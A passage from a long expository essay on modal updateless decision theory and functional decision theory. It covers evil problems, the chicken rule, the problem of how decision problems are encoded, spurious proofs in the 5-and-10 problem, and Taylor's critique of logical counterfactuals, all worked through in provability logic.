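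Accepting these axioms requires little more than trusting PA. If PA proves only truths, then it is consistent, so PA+1 also has only true axioms and is consistent, and so on up the series. But the result applies only to closed formulas. If the prize depended on an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, the problem would contain a letter for that conjecture, and there might be no n for which PA+n settles it.

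### How the two results fit together

The evil problems are consistent with the optimality theorem because the theorem allows a different n for each problem. For any fixed n, modal UDT in PA+n is itself a modal decision theory, so it has an evil problem.

One can calculate how different versions do in each other's evil problems. Suppose there are two actions and every version tests action 1 first.

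| Theory used for the search | Evil problem for PA | Evil problem for PA+2 | Evil problem for PA+4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PA | second prize | second prize | second prize |
| PA+2 | first prize | second prize | second prize |
| PA+4 | first prize | first prize | second prize |

In all three problems, action 1 gets second prize and action 2 gets first prize. The problems differ only in how hard those payoffs are to prove. In its own evil problem, the version that searches in PA+n takes action 1, but PA+n cannot prove that it does, while PA+(n+2) can. The version that searches in PA+2 can therefore prove what the PA version does in the PA version's evil problem, and it wins first prize there by taking action 2. But it gets second prize in its own evil problem.

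Modal UDT in PA+k gets the best outcome in every fair problem with at most k boxes, so the evil problem that defeats it must contain more than k boxes, however it is written. A designer who knew that the agent would face only fair problems with up to a thousand boxes could choose PA+1000 and be certain of optimal results.

A comment on *Third-person counterfactuals* suggests that the agent could find the right strength for itself. It would search in PA first, move to PA+1 if it could not prove where some action leads, and continue up to a fixed limit. The commenter hoped that such agents would come closer to optimal behaviour as the limit rises. But an agent with a fixed limit is still a modal decision theory, so it too would have an evil problem. Without a limit, no single formula of GL could describe the search.

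Evil problems look less damaging if we compare the actions open to one agent instead of comparing different agents. Had T chosen differently, the copy of T inside the problem would have done so too, and T would still have received second prize. *Third-person counterfactuals* makes this comparison precise by defining an action as leading to an outcome if GL proves that the action implies the outcome and does not prove that the agent avoids the action. If every action leads to some outcome in this sense, modal UDT takes one that leads to the best of those outcomes. In the evil problem for modal UDT, both actions lead to second prize, so it could not have done better. Fallenstein called this second optimality result rather trivial, since its test of modal UDT uses the same kind of proof that modal UDT uses to choose.

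### Why an optimal agent has to play chicken

The optimality theorems leave open whether a very different method could do equally well. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen proved in 2014 that no such method exists for agents that learn about the world by asking what is provable. To do equally well, an agent of this kind must resemble the one in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which takes any action that it provably does not take, and otherwise compares provable payoffs.

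The agent has finitely many actions. It can ask an oracle, for any action and any number u, whether PA proves "if I take this action, the payoff is u". It has no other source of information about the universe. Benson-Tilsen assumes that the universe is *transparent*, meaning that for every action PA proves at least one such sentence.

The oracle can then give only two kinds of answers about an action. If PA proves that the agent will not take the action, the oracle confirms every payoff, because every implication about the action is vacuously provable. If PA does not prove this, the oracle confirms exactly one payoff, because proofs of two different payoffs would together prove that the agent does not take the action. Playing chicken against an action means taking it when the oracle confirms every payoff for it.

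A *simple* universe looks up the agent's action in a finite table and returns the payoff listed there. By the **uniqueness theorem**, any agent of this kind that always halts and gets the highest payoff in every simple universe must play chicken against each action in turn. If PA rules out none of the actions, the agent must take the one with the highest provable payoff.

With two actions, one can see why by comparing an agent that plays chicken against both actions with one that plays chicken only against action 1.

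| Payoffs confirmed for action 1 | Payoffs confirmed for action 2 | Plays chicken against both | Plays chicken only against action 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all | all | action 1 | action 1 |
| one | all | action 2 | action 1 |
| one | one | the better action | the better action |

The agent in the last column looks sensible, since it compares the payoffs whenever it knows both. But Löb's theorem prevents it from ever knowing both:

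1. Suppose that PA proves that this agent takes action 1. PA then also proves that it does not take action 2, so the oracle confirms every payoff for action 2.
2. That leaves only the top two rows, and the agent takes action 1 in both.
3. PA can carry out this argument. It therefore proves "if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, the agent takes action 1".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and the agent does so.

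The argument holds whatever action 2 pays, so the agent takes action 1 even if action 1 pays $1 and action 2 pays $1,000,000. This agent is therefore not optimal. An agent that plays chicken against both actions avoids this problem. It takes action 1 at depth 0 and action 2 at depth 1. From depth 2 on, PA rules out neither action, so the agent learns both payoffs and takes the better one.

Benson-Tilsen's general proof extends this to any finite number of actions. Benson-Tilsen first assumes that the oracle confirms every payoff for every action, and works out which action the agent would take. The next step gives that action its true payoff, leaves the others unchanged, and works out the agent's choice again. This continues until the agent repeats an action. An argument that uses Löb's theorem at each step shows that the agent really takes this repeated action.

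If some action has not come up by the time the agent chooses, PA proves that the agent never takes it, so the agent never learns that action's true payoff. Raising that payoff above all the others would make the agent suboptimal without changing what it does. An optimal agent must therefore go through every action before it chooses. It can play chicken with the actions in any order, and can use the payoffs of those it has already checked to decide which one comes next.

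Each assumption of the theorem excludes some agents or universes:

- **The agent halts whatever the oracle answers.** This includes combinations of answers that never occur, so the theorem does not cover agents that would run forever on some of them. Benson-Tilsen thought that such an agent might still be optimal. The proof needs the agent to halt only on the combinations that come up along the way.
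- **The agent learns only about provable payoffs.** This excludes an agent that reads the universe's program and looks up the best action in the table, which would not need to play chicken. Benson-Tilsen restricted the agent's access because of a problem with two agents that follow the same theory. If one of them could see the whole program, it might decide that the best policy for the theory is for the other agent to hand over everything it owns.
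- **There is no highest possible payoff.** The proof must always be able to give a neglected action a higher payoff than the rest. Modal UDT, which starts its search from the best outcome, requires a finite list of outcomes and so falls outside the theorem.
- **The universe is transparent.** Simple universes always are, so this assumption does not weaken the claim that an agent must play chicken to be optimal in all of them. But it excludes many universes that contain a second agent with an oracle. PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency, and if PA were inconsistent, the second agent's oracle would answer yes to every question. PA therefore often cannot prove what the second agent will do, or what the first agent's actions will lead to.

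## The objection that the encoding already contains the answer

Modal UDT can only work on a problem that someone has written as formulas. The formulas specify what depends on the agent's action, which is what FDT and its rivals disagree about. According to this objection, whoever writes the formulas has already chosen the answer, and the logic only derives it.

Slepnev, who devised the method, accepts much of this objection. In *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, he called it "a bit tautological" because once people agree to write decision problems in this form, "FDT is the only answer that works at all".

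Slepnev's 2014 post as cousin_it had a hint of circularity. He suggested that a deterministic problem is fair if every action provably implies some outcome, and then observed that his approach obviously gives the right answer in exactly these problems. This standard excludes some provably extensional problems, such as the one where first prize depends on whether PA is consistent. PA proves no outcome for action 1 in that problem, and modal UDT searching in PA gets only second prize, so a critic could say that the standard leaves out a case his method gets wrong.

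### Finding the answer without any proofs

If the payoff formulas contain no □ operators, finding the best action doesn't require provability logic. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who runs the agent, let a mean that the agent takes one box. Replacing a with ⊤ in the payoff formulas gives $1,000,000, and replacing it with ⊥ gives $1,000. The fixed point only confirms that one-boxing is better.

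A causal decision theorist would accept this comparison but reject the formula behind it, which makes box B full exactly when a is true. They would instead write the contents of the box as fixed. With that formula, modal UDT takes both boxes, so each side's formula leads to the answer that side already favored.

Nozick's description of the problem does not settle which formula is right, because it leaves out how the predictor makes her predictions. William MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that she could do better than chance without modelling the agent. For example, Scots might tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and she might only check where the agent comes from. FDT would then treat the prediction as merely correlated with the agent's choice and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would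 two-box in most versions of the problem that motivated it. Demski suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept this result. Either way, the encoder has to know how the predictor works before writing the formula for box B.

### Two ways to encode the smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and cancer costs it $1,000,000, but only the lesion causes cancer. Let a mean that the agent smokes, and suppose that everyone with the lesion gets cancer.

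One encoder treats the lesion as a chance event with a probability of, say, 10%. The expected value is then −$99,000 for smoking and −$100,000 for refraining. The better outcome occurs exactly when a is true. Modal UDT first checks whether PA proves a → a. PA does, so the agent smokes.

To capture the correlation between smoking and the lesion, another encoder writes "the agent has the lesion" as a. Smoking then yields −$999,000 and refraining yields $0. The better outcome occurs exactly when ¬a is true, which gives the equation from the blackmail problem, a ↔ □¬a. Its solution is false, so the agent refrains.

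The first encoding gives the same answer as CDT and FDT, and the second gives the same answer as standard EDT. The story has features of both encodings, since the lesion is there before the agent chooses and also influences the choice. A modal decision problem cannot represent that influence. Its formulas can make the outcome depend on the agent's action, but the action depends only on the decision theory and on what PA proves. The encoder must therefore either leave out the correlation or make the lesion depend on the choice.

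It is also unclear how the lesion is supposed to work. Johannes Treutlein, in *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017), asks whether the lesion changes the agent's decision theory, its preferences or its information. If it changes the preferences, an agent that already knows how much it likes smoking learns nothing more about its health by deciding to smoke. A participant in the discussion *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* notes that only in some versions of the problem can the agent check whether it enjoys smoking. If the lesion interferes with the agent's reasoning, some strategies may not be available to it.

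Treutlein tried to remove the ambiguity with the *Coin Flip Creation* problem. Omega tosses a coin before creating the agent. On heads, Omega puts $1,000,000 in one box and creates an agent that will take only that box. On tails, Omega leaves that box empty and creates an agent that will take both boxes. Treutlein thought EDT would rightly take one box, while CDT and logical theories like FDT would take both.

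Two commenters who knew the logical theories well then gave opposite answers. One, who had implemented UDT as logical formulas, said that a self-interested UDT agent would take one box, because the setup makes it provable that one-boxing implies finding the money. Another said that FDT takes both boxes, because the decision does not affect the coin. The answers correspond to different encodings. If "the box is full" is encoded as *a*, the agent takes one box. If the box's contents depend on a fair coin, the agent takes both, because two-boxing is worth $501,000 and one-boxing $500,000.

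When Treutlein asked the first commenter about the smoking lesion, the commenter would answer clearly only if someone first restated the problem in terms of Omega and specified whether the agent was selfish or altruistic. A third commenter doubted that Coin Flip Creation was a proper decision problem, because Omega could not put an agent that always one-boxes into the tails case.

### Two ways to encode a twin

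In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Suppose an agent plays against its twin, and let a mean that the agent cooperates. One encoding also uses a for the twin's cooperation. Another uses a separate constant, such as ⊥ for a twin that always defects.

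| Agent's payoff | What has to happen | Twin encoded as a | Twin encoded as ⊥ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 | agent defects, twin cooperates | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| $2 | both cooperate | a | ⊥ |
| $1 | both defect | ¬a | ¬a |
| $0 | agent cooperates, twin defects | ⊥ | a |

The column for the shared letter is the same as in Newcomb's problem with four listed payoffs, so the agent cooperates and gets $2. If the encoding uses the constant instead and the agent tests cooperating first, the equation is a ↔ □¬a, so the agent defects and gets $1. It would also defect if the constant were ⊤, which represents a twin that always cooperates.

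Both encodings in the table fit the claim that the twin does whatever the agent does. With the shared letter both players cooperate, and with ⊥ both defect, so watching them would not reveal which encoding was right. The encodings differ only in what the twin would have done if the agent had acted differently, and GL does not determine which one fits the story.

The agent's action depends on whether PA can prove that the two actions match. When the twin always defects, the solution for the agent's action is □⊥. This is false, so the agent defects too, but PA cannot prove that the actions match. Now suppose the encoder writes the twin as □□⊥ → □⊥, which does not contain a. The agent's own action was equivalent to this formula in Newcomb's problem. Since fixed points are unique, PA proves that the agent's action is equivalent to it here too, and the agent cooperates. The agent defects against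 a twin encoded as ⊤, even though that twin also cooperates.

### Asking for an "FDTbot"

*Algorithmic formalization of FDT?* (May 2022) asks why people have to consult each other about what FDT recommends, and why they often get different answers. One can find out what a chess program would do by running it, and the question was whether there was an "FDTbot" that could be run on decision problems in the same way.

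One person replied by linking to the Haskell implementation of modal UDT, so in a sense the bot had existed since 2015. But its user has to supply the decision problem as formulas, and according to another reply, this is the main obstacle. Decision problems are "almost always grossly underspecified", and FDT depends more on the structure of a scenario than simpler theories do. There is no standard language for describing how the parts of a scenario are related.

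In the same reply, the respondent named the number of policies as another obstacle, since an agent with two possible acts that observes 6 bits of information has 2⁶⁴ policies, about 18 quintillion. The respondent could not think of any FDT problem with more than three binary inputs that anyone had answered correctly, and said that even some with two were controversial. The questioner thought this limited FDT's usefulness "quite a bit", because in mathematics one can at least type in an unambiguous expression and have software solve it.

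Faster computers would help with the large number of policies but not with the underspecification. To encode the smoking lesion problem for the bot, someone would first have to decide whether to treat the lesion as a matter of chance or as equivalent to *a*, and would know the answer once they had decided.

An unnamed correspondent of Soares made a more general suggestion in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), that FDT might simply be a way of clarifying ambiguous games. The correspondent argued that game theorists can solve a problem with their standard methods once someone states it precisely and without contradiction. On this view, people's decision theories are not wrong, but people do not know how to formalise problems that contain very good predictors.

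Soares disagreed, and his main counterexample was the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists insist that defecting is rational, but two FDT agents who know they both follow FDT cooperate. He argued that when game theorists assume common knowledge of rationality, they are in effect assuming that all the players follow CDT.

In the modal version, this disagreement is about how to represent the twin. A game theorist gives the two players separate letters and holds one fixed while varying the other, but an FDT theorist uses one letter for both. Once they have chosen an encoding, neither needs a special theory to compare $2 with $1, so the correspondent is right that standard methods are enough from there. But Soares is right that the disagreement is substantive, because those methods do not determine which encoding to use. Soares says elsewhere in the exchange that how to set up the counterfactuals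 "is the very point under contention".

### What other theories need as input

One reply to the objection is that every formal decision theory requires someone to model the problem first. CDT needs a causal graph, and it recommends the wrong action if the graph is wrong. EDT needs a probability distribution that covers the agent's own actions. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent certain that it will one-box cannot consider two-boxing, because it cannot condition on an event with probability zero. An EDT agent with extreme enough beliefs about its own actions can take any action at all. They present FDT's need for a graph of logical dependencies as the counterpart of CDT's need for a causal graph.

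The comparison with CDT is fair up to a point. CDT cannot work on a story until someone models it, and nobody calls CDT empty for that reason. But people can discover causal structure by experiment, and FDT has no comparable way to discover logical dependence. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a blogger's critique from 2026, argues that FDT's defenders cannot set aside the lack of such a method as an unsolved problem, because FDT needs to know which logical dependences hold before it can recommend anything.

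According to the critique, FDT could try to fill the gap with statistics in two ways. First, the agent could ask what it would expect if it learned that its algorithm would output a certain action. But then FDT refuses to smoke in the lesion problem, because learning that its algorithm outputs "smoke" would be evidence that the agent has the lesion. Second, FDT could count only correlations with other algorithms. The critique's counterexample is an algorithm that checks whether the agent has the lesion and, if so, damages the agent's health and makes the agent more likely to smoke. Smoking again looks bad, although it causes no harm.

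Modal UDT handles this second case well if the encoder treats the lesion as a matter of chance. The scanning algorithm's output then depends on the lesion and not on a, so PA cannot derive a benefit from refraining, and the agent smokes. The agent doesn't have to decide whether two algorithms are similar or how strongly their outputs correlate. But this works only because the encoder has already made the lesion independent of the choice.

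### When the encoder has no choice

The encoder has much less freedom if the problem consists of programs instead of a story. *From halting oracles to modal logic* requires that PA prove each formula equivalent to what its program does. Two encoders who meet this condition may write different formulas, but PA will prove the formulas equivalent, and the agent will act the same way. If the twin's program is a copy of the agent's, nobody can correctly encode the twin as ⊥ unless PA proves that the agent defects.

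This also answers part of an objection by MacAskill, who argues that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that differs from an ordinary one only in showing a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. The two calculators run the same algorithm in different notations if the minus sign has the opposite meaning abroad, and different algorithms if it has the same meaning.

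An agent that searches for proofs does not need to decide between these descriptions if a payoff depends on what the displays show. Given programs for both calculators, PA proves that one display has a minus sign exactly when the other does not.

MacAskill's objection still applies to the step from a physical system to a program. He points out that on most accounts of computation, a single physical process runs many algorithms at once. A participant in *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* also thought that FDT wrongly assumes a unique mapping from physical systems to functions. The encoder has to choose a mapping before PA can prove anything about the calculators.

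Another of Soares's examples in MIRI's exchange suggests a rule for encoding stories. An agent can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of hitting its brain, which would make it do the opposite of what it would normally do and cost it $1,000 for a hospital visit. The agent is told that it will take the $100 if and only if the ray hits it. An EDT agent therefore takes the $1. CDT and FDT agents take the $100 without being hit, so what they were told was false. Soares concludes that whether such a description is consistent depends on the algorithm the agent runs.

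A modal decision problem can take any agent, so its formulas should be correct for every agent. This rules out the formula "the ray hits if and only if the agent takes the $100", because an agent that always takes the $100 would not attract cosmic rays. For the same reason, if the lesion is present from birth and nothing about it depends on the agent's program, the encoder should treat it as a matter of chance. The encoder should use the letter a for a "twin" if the word means a copy of whichever agent is playing, but a constant may be correct if it means a particular person who happens to resemble the agent.

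The rule settles many cases the way FDT's defenders want, and for a stated reason. But to apply it, the encoder has to know what would change if a different agent were in the slot. If a program calls the agent as a subroutine, the encoder can replace the subroutine and run the program again. For a person with a lesion, the encoder first has to decide whether the lesion is part of the agent or part of its surroundings.

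When the encoder doesn't know how a predictor works, the problem can include a probability for each possibility. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's program, and otherwise the contents of box B do not depend on it. One-boxing then gains 1% of $1,000,000, or $10,000, on average, at a cost of $1,000, so the agent takes one box. It would take both if the chance were below 0.1%.

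This partly answers another of MacAskill's complaints, that FDT's advice changes abruptly. He imagines a physical process that influences both the agent's choice and the contents of the box. As the process gradually comes to resemble a predictor, FDT must at some point switch from taking two boxes to taking one. If the encoder is unsure whether the process models the agent, the switch comes where the two options have equal expected value, as in any decision under uncertainty. But assigning probabilities doesn't help if MacAskill is right that there is no fact about whether the process models the agent.

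### What remains to be proved after the encoding

Slepnev's remark that FDT is the only answer left is too strong, because different algorithms can do different things with the same formulas. Modal UDT gets second prize in its own evil problem, while an agent that always takes the other action gets first prize. By the uniqueness theorem, an agent that compares provable payoffs is optimal only if it also plays chicken against every action. Neither result follows from the choice of encoding.

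The twin encoded as □□⊥ → □⊥ is another example. That formula is true, so this twin cooperates whatever the agent does. Substituting each action into the payoffs gives $3 for defecting and $2 for cooperating. Modal UDT searching in PA cooperates anyway, because it can prove that its action matches the twin's but not that the twin cooperates. PA+2 proves that the twin cooperates, so modal UDT searching in PA+2 defects and gets $3. The difference comes from the axioms, since the encoding is the same in both cases.

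Writing the formulas also exposes assumptions that are easy to miss in a story. Without the formulas, the commenters on Coin Flip Creation could have argued indefinitely about what UDT "would do", but their disagreement is about whether "the box is full" is defined as *a* or as a coin toss. Even people who know the formulas can be wrong about what follows from them, as Fallenstein and Soares found when their program contradicted their whiteboard proof.

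The objection therefore succeeds against modal UDT as an argument for one-boxing. A causal decision theorist can run the same algorithm on a formula that holds the box's contents fixed, and nothing in GL shows that this formula is wrong. The objection does not show that the method is uninformative, since an agent's action can be hard to derive from a given set of formulas and can depend on the strength of its axioms. The objection is strongest for problems about people, whose "programs" nobody has written down, and weakest for problems already stated as source code.

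## Whether provable implication is the "what if" that the theory needs

FDT depends on what would happen if the agent's function returned a different action. Modal UDT depends on whether PA proves "if I take this action, the outcome is such-and-such". These are different questions, even when everyone accepts the formulas. In classical logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. If an agent takes $5 rather than $10, then "if I take $10, I get $10" and "if I take $10, I get $0" are both true of it.

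Requiring a proof excludes most, but not all, of these accidental truths. A deterministic agent takes exactly one action, and Soares and Fallenstein say that choosing among actions requires a theory of what would happen if a deterministic part of the world did something it does not do. They add that this theory "does not yet exist".

### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Suppose it finds a valid proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $0. It then takes the $5 and ends up with $5 less than it could have had, although its reasoning was correct. PA has proved nothing false, because the claim about the $10 is vacuously true when the agent does not take the $10.

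Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Fallenstein with first noticing the danger and describes an agent that is misled by such a proof. The agent checks a proof it receives from outside. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it works on the problem itself. This procedure looks safe because the agent never accepts an invalid proof.

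Suppose, however, that the proof comes from a malicious program. The program goes through all PA proofs until it finds one for the sentence S, "taking $5 yields $5, and taking $10 yields $0". Löb's theorem shows that it will find one:

1. Suppose that PA proves S. The malicious program then finds a proof of S and passes it to the agent, which checks it and takes $5.
2. An agent that takes $5 gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take $10, so the second half is vacuously true.
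3. So if PA proves S, then S is true. PA can carry out this argument from the text of the programs, and therefore proves □S → S.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. The malicious program finds the proof, and the agent takes $5.

The argument would work equally well if S were the statement that taking $10 leads to a fine of $1,000,000. In provability logic, let a mean that the agent takes $5. S is then equivalent to a, and the agent takes $5 if PA proves S, so the equation is a ↔ □a. This is Henkin's sentence, and its solution is ⊤.

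An agent that searches for proofs itself and stops at the first one it finds could find the same proof by bad luck. Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, and describes them as having "too much self-knowledge". The more an agent can prove about its own choice, the more vacuous implications it can prove about the actions it rejects.

### Playing chicken, openly or implicitly

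The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* guards against this with the chicken rule, which makes it take any action that PA proves it will not take. Assuming PA proves only truths, it never proves that the agent won't take a particular action. So PA cannot prove that taking $10 yields $0, just as it could not prove that one-boxing yields $42 in Newcomb's problem.

In arithmetic the agent never applies the chicken rule. But because of the rule, PA stays consistent when "the agent takes this action" is added to it, whichever available action is meant, so PA can draw conclusions from the supposition without proving everything. A commenter on the 2014 post by cousin_it noted that EDT needs something similar, since an agent certain of its choice cannot condition on the other actions. The chicken rule keeps the agent from proving its choice in advance, so the conditional probabilities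 stay defined.

Modal UDT gets a similar effect by searching from the best outcome down. If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, it also proves that the action leads to the best outcome, so the search stops there and never reaches a proof that an action leads to something bad. One commenter recalled learning of this implicit way of playing chicken from Will Sawin.

World-by-world evaluation shows how four agents fare in the 5-and-10 problem. The second agent applies the chicken rule to the $10 bill before the $5 bill.

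| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | In arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes $5 if PA proves S | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Applies the chicken rule, then compares payoffs | $10 | $5 | $10 | $10 |
| Modal UDT, testing $10 first | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Modal UDT, testing $5 first | $5 | $10 | $10 | $10 |

### Why the remaining spurious proofs do little harm

Searching from the top does not remove every spurious proof. In his post, Slepnev accepted that an action the agent does not take may provably imply several outcomes. He wrote that he designed his approach so that these implications never lead to a suboptimal outcome, and he left the proof of this as "an easy exercise".

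In the comments, a reader used the two bills to correct the stronger claim that the agent finds no spurious proofs. If the agent tests $10 first, PA proves that it takes $10. PA therefore proves that it does not take $5, and so proves both "if I take $5, I get $5" and "if I take $5, I get $10". The second is spurious, but the agent already has the $10. The reader proposed instead that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals, and Slepnev agreed.

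Suppose PA proves that the agent will not take some action. PA then proves that this action implies the best outcome on the list, so the agent will find a proof that an action, not necessarily the same one, implies the best outcome, and will take that action. Since PA proves only truths, the agent gets the best outcome. Therefore, if the agent gets anything less, PA has not ruled out any action, and none of the implications it proves is vacuous.

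This is all the agent needs in a fair problem whose payoff formulas contain no boxes. PA can prove what every action yields, and if it does not refute an action, it cannot prove a second, incompatible payoff for it, so the agent compares the true payoffs. But the disjunction only concerns implications that are provable because PA refutes the action, and an implication can be misleading in another way.

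### A proof about why the agent would act

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe in which action 2 always yields $5. Action 1 yields $10 if PA is consistent and $0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields $10, and otherwise takes action 2.

PA is consistent, so action 1 would yield $10. Yet PA proves that action 1 yields $0:

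1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1. Given its program, PA must prove that action 1 yields $10.
2. If PA proves this, it also proves that it does so, and hence that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA therefore proves that the payoff is $10. The universe pays $10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and action 1 yields $0.

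If a stands for "the agent takes action 1", the equation is a ↔ □(a → ¬□⊥). Its solution is □⊥, so the agent takes action 2 and gets $5.

PA does not refute a here, since doing so would prove PA's own consistency. The implication is therefore not vacuous in PA, and a chicken rule that looks for a proof of ¬a would not find one. The conjecture in the title, by Scott Garrabrant, linked genuine logical counterfactuals to the length of proofs. Proof length does not help here. Spurious implications might have longer proofs when they rely on a proof that the agent does not act, but PA has no such proof in this case, and it has no proof that action 1 yields anything other than $0.

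The post argues that we should trust the intuition that $0 is not what would really happen, and the four steps support this. They work backwards from action 1 to what would have made the agent take it, which is a proof that would exist in PA only if PA were inconsistent. None of the steps deals with the effects of action 1.

Soares and Fallenstein find the same error in EDT. They imagine an agent that almost certainly takes a bad action, and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent is damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset, which makes that action look worse than it is. In the example above, the inconsistency of PA plays the role of the cosmic rays.

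Modal UDT does no better than the simpler agent if it tests action 1 first. It takes action 1 only at depth 0, where PA is inconsistent, so PA proves that action 1 yields $0. If it tests action 2 first, the result changes:

| Tested first | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 and later | What PA proves about action 1 | Payoff in arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| action 1 | action 1 | action 2 | action 2 | it yields $0 | $5 |
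| action 2 | action 2 | action 1 | action 1 | it yields $10 | $10 |

This is strong evidence against reading provable implication as "what would happen". The universe is the same in both rows, and what action 1 would yield should not depend on the order in which an agent goes through its list.

Adding the axiom that PA is consistent fixes the example, as the optimality theorem guarantees for every fair problem. PA+1 proves that action 1 yields $10, so an agent that searches in PA+1 takes action 1. The theorem guarantees a good choice, but not that the agent's other implications describe what would happen.

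A small change to the problem makes it unfair and defeats modal UDT in both orders. Suppose action 1 yields $10 unless PA proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it yields $0. Any agent that really takes action 1 gets $10, because PA proves only truths. Modal UDT still takes the $5, because at the one depth where it takes action 1, PA has "proved" that it will not, so action 1 yields $0 there. An agent with an explicit chicken rule also takes the $5, because its rule makes it take action 1 just when PA proves that it will not, and action 1 then yields $0. Such a proof is a strange reason to take the action, though the rule does keep PA from proving that the agent will not take it.

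The test in *Third-person counterfactuals* requires a provable implication and no proof that the agent avoids the action. This test also fails to catch the error in the original problem, because both conditions hold for action 1 and $0 when modal UDT tests action 1 first.

### Taylor's argument that the counterfactuals do not exist

The examples so far suggest that provable implication is an imperfect stand-in for the real counterfactual, but Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2026) argues in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that there is no real counterfactual. The title refers to a fable in which mice agree that a bell on the cat would keep them safe, but none of them can put it there.

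Her target is the published formula for FDT, which uses the *do* operator on the agent's own output. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot say how to construct the graph this requires, but call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Taylor argues first that the problem is difficult, impossible or ill-posed, and that it is a philosophical one. Her own view is the strongest of these: the problem is not well posed. Her argument for this view has two premises:

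- FDT needs what she calls *computational logical counterfactuals*.
- There are no such things.

She concludes that FDT is ill-defined and that nobody can adequately formalise it. She had already criticised logical counterfactuals in 2020, and notes that Wei Dai did so briefly in 2019.

Her definition starts from a consistent theory, such as PA, that can prove facts about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of computer programs. If a machine halts on some input, the theory proves that it halts and what it returns. A computational logical counterfactual supposes something false about such a machine, for example that it returns y on an input for which it returns z. The definition also covers any supposition that obviously and provably implies a false one of this kind.

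Under these conditions the supposition contradicts the theory. For example, we might suppose that a program that adds 6288 and 1048 returns 7337. PA proves that it returns 7336, so PA together with the supposition proves everything. To avoid this, we have to give up some other assumption. We could suppose that this program makes a mistake in carrying a digit, in which case a calculator on the other side of the world still shows 7336. Or we could suppose that the sum itself is different, in which case the other calculator also shows 7337. FDT requires the second reading for both calculators and predictors, but the program's text does not determine which reading is correct.

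Probabilities over mathematical claims do not determine which counterfactuals are correct. *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* gives an example in which you guess that a coin will land heads, it lands tails, and you ask how it would have landed had you guessed tails. The obvious answer is that it would still have landed tails. But if you instead hold fixed that your guess and the coin differ, it would have landed heads. A causal model explains why the second answer is silly, but there is no such model for mathematical facts. A logical inductor supplies only a joint distribution, which gives no reason to hold one quantity fixed instead of the other.

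Newcomb's problem has the same structure. A causal decision theorist holds the contents of box B fixed, while an FDT agent holds fixed that the prediction matches the act. If Taylor is right, no fact about logic favours holding one fixed rather than the other, so defenders of FDT need some other reason for their choice.

### How FDT's defenders can respond

FDT's proponents had already granted much of her first premise. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a complete specification of FDT requires a substantial account of logical counterfactuals and of what makes two algorithms similar, but adds that the classic decision problems do not need one. Their descriptions state what the predictor does, so people can agree on the graph. This is a fair defence of using FDT on Newcomb's problem, but it gives no reason to think that the general theory exists.

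Another response is to build a substitute that serves the same purpose. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, by a self-described "just barely" published academic decision theorist, grants that FDT may be under-defined but holds that defined variants can achieve its aims. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* accepts that FDT has no axiomatic system yet, but speculates that FDT might be limited enough in scope to have one if one strictly separates the alternative models the agent considers from the mathematics that holds in the actual world.

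One can argue from everyday planning that the counterfactuals are not mysterious. In *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a customer sues a delivery robot that promised the shortest route and took an hour. The customer's simulation shows that another launch would have taken 15 minutes. The robot replies that this simulation covers only the pizza's flight. It says that a complete simulation would include the robot itself, whose programming makes the other launch impossible, so nobody can show that the other launch would not have taken six hours.

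The judge accepts the simpler simulation because robots use it for planning. A robot that tries to plan with the complete one sees only a simulated self starting a simulation, and so on until the memory runs out. The parable is a good argument that a useful "what if" leaves the agent's own program out of the model. This works because the pizza's flight does not depend on that program. In Newcomb's problem the program does matter, since the predictor runs it, so someone has to decide whether leaving out the agent also means leaving out the predictor's copy. The narrator ends by wondering whether one could plan with the complete simulation.

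### Whether modal UDT escapes the argument

When someone asked for an "FDTbot" in 2022, Taylor named modal UDT as an algorithm within the FDT family. In a 2026 post, she argued that FDT cannot be adequately formalised. The two statements are compatible because the later post uses "FDT" only for the published formula and explicitly sets UDT aside. An algorithm can belong to the same family as that formula and recommend one-boxing for similar reasons without defining the formula's *do* operator.

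Modal UDT checks whether PA proves a certain conditional, and that question has a definite answer even when the answer is unhelpful. It does not need a computational logical counterfactual, because it never has to work out what would be true if its program returned something else. Taylor's second premise could therefore be true without making any modal UDT agent ill-defined.

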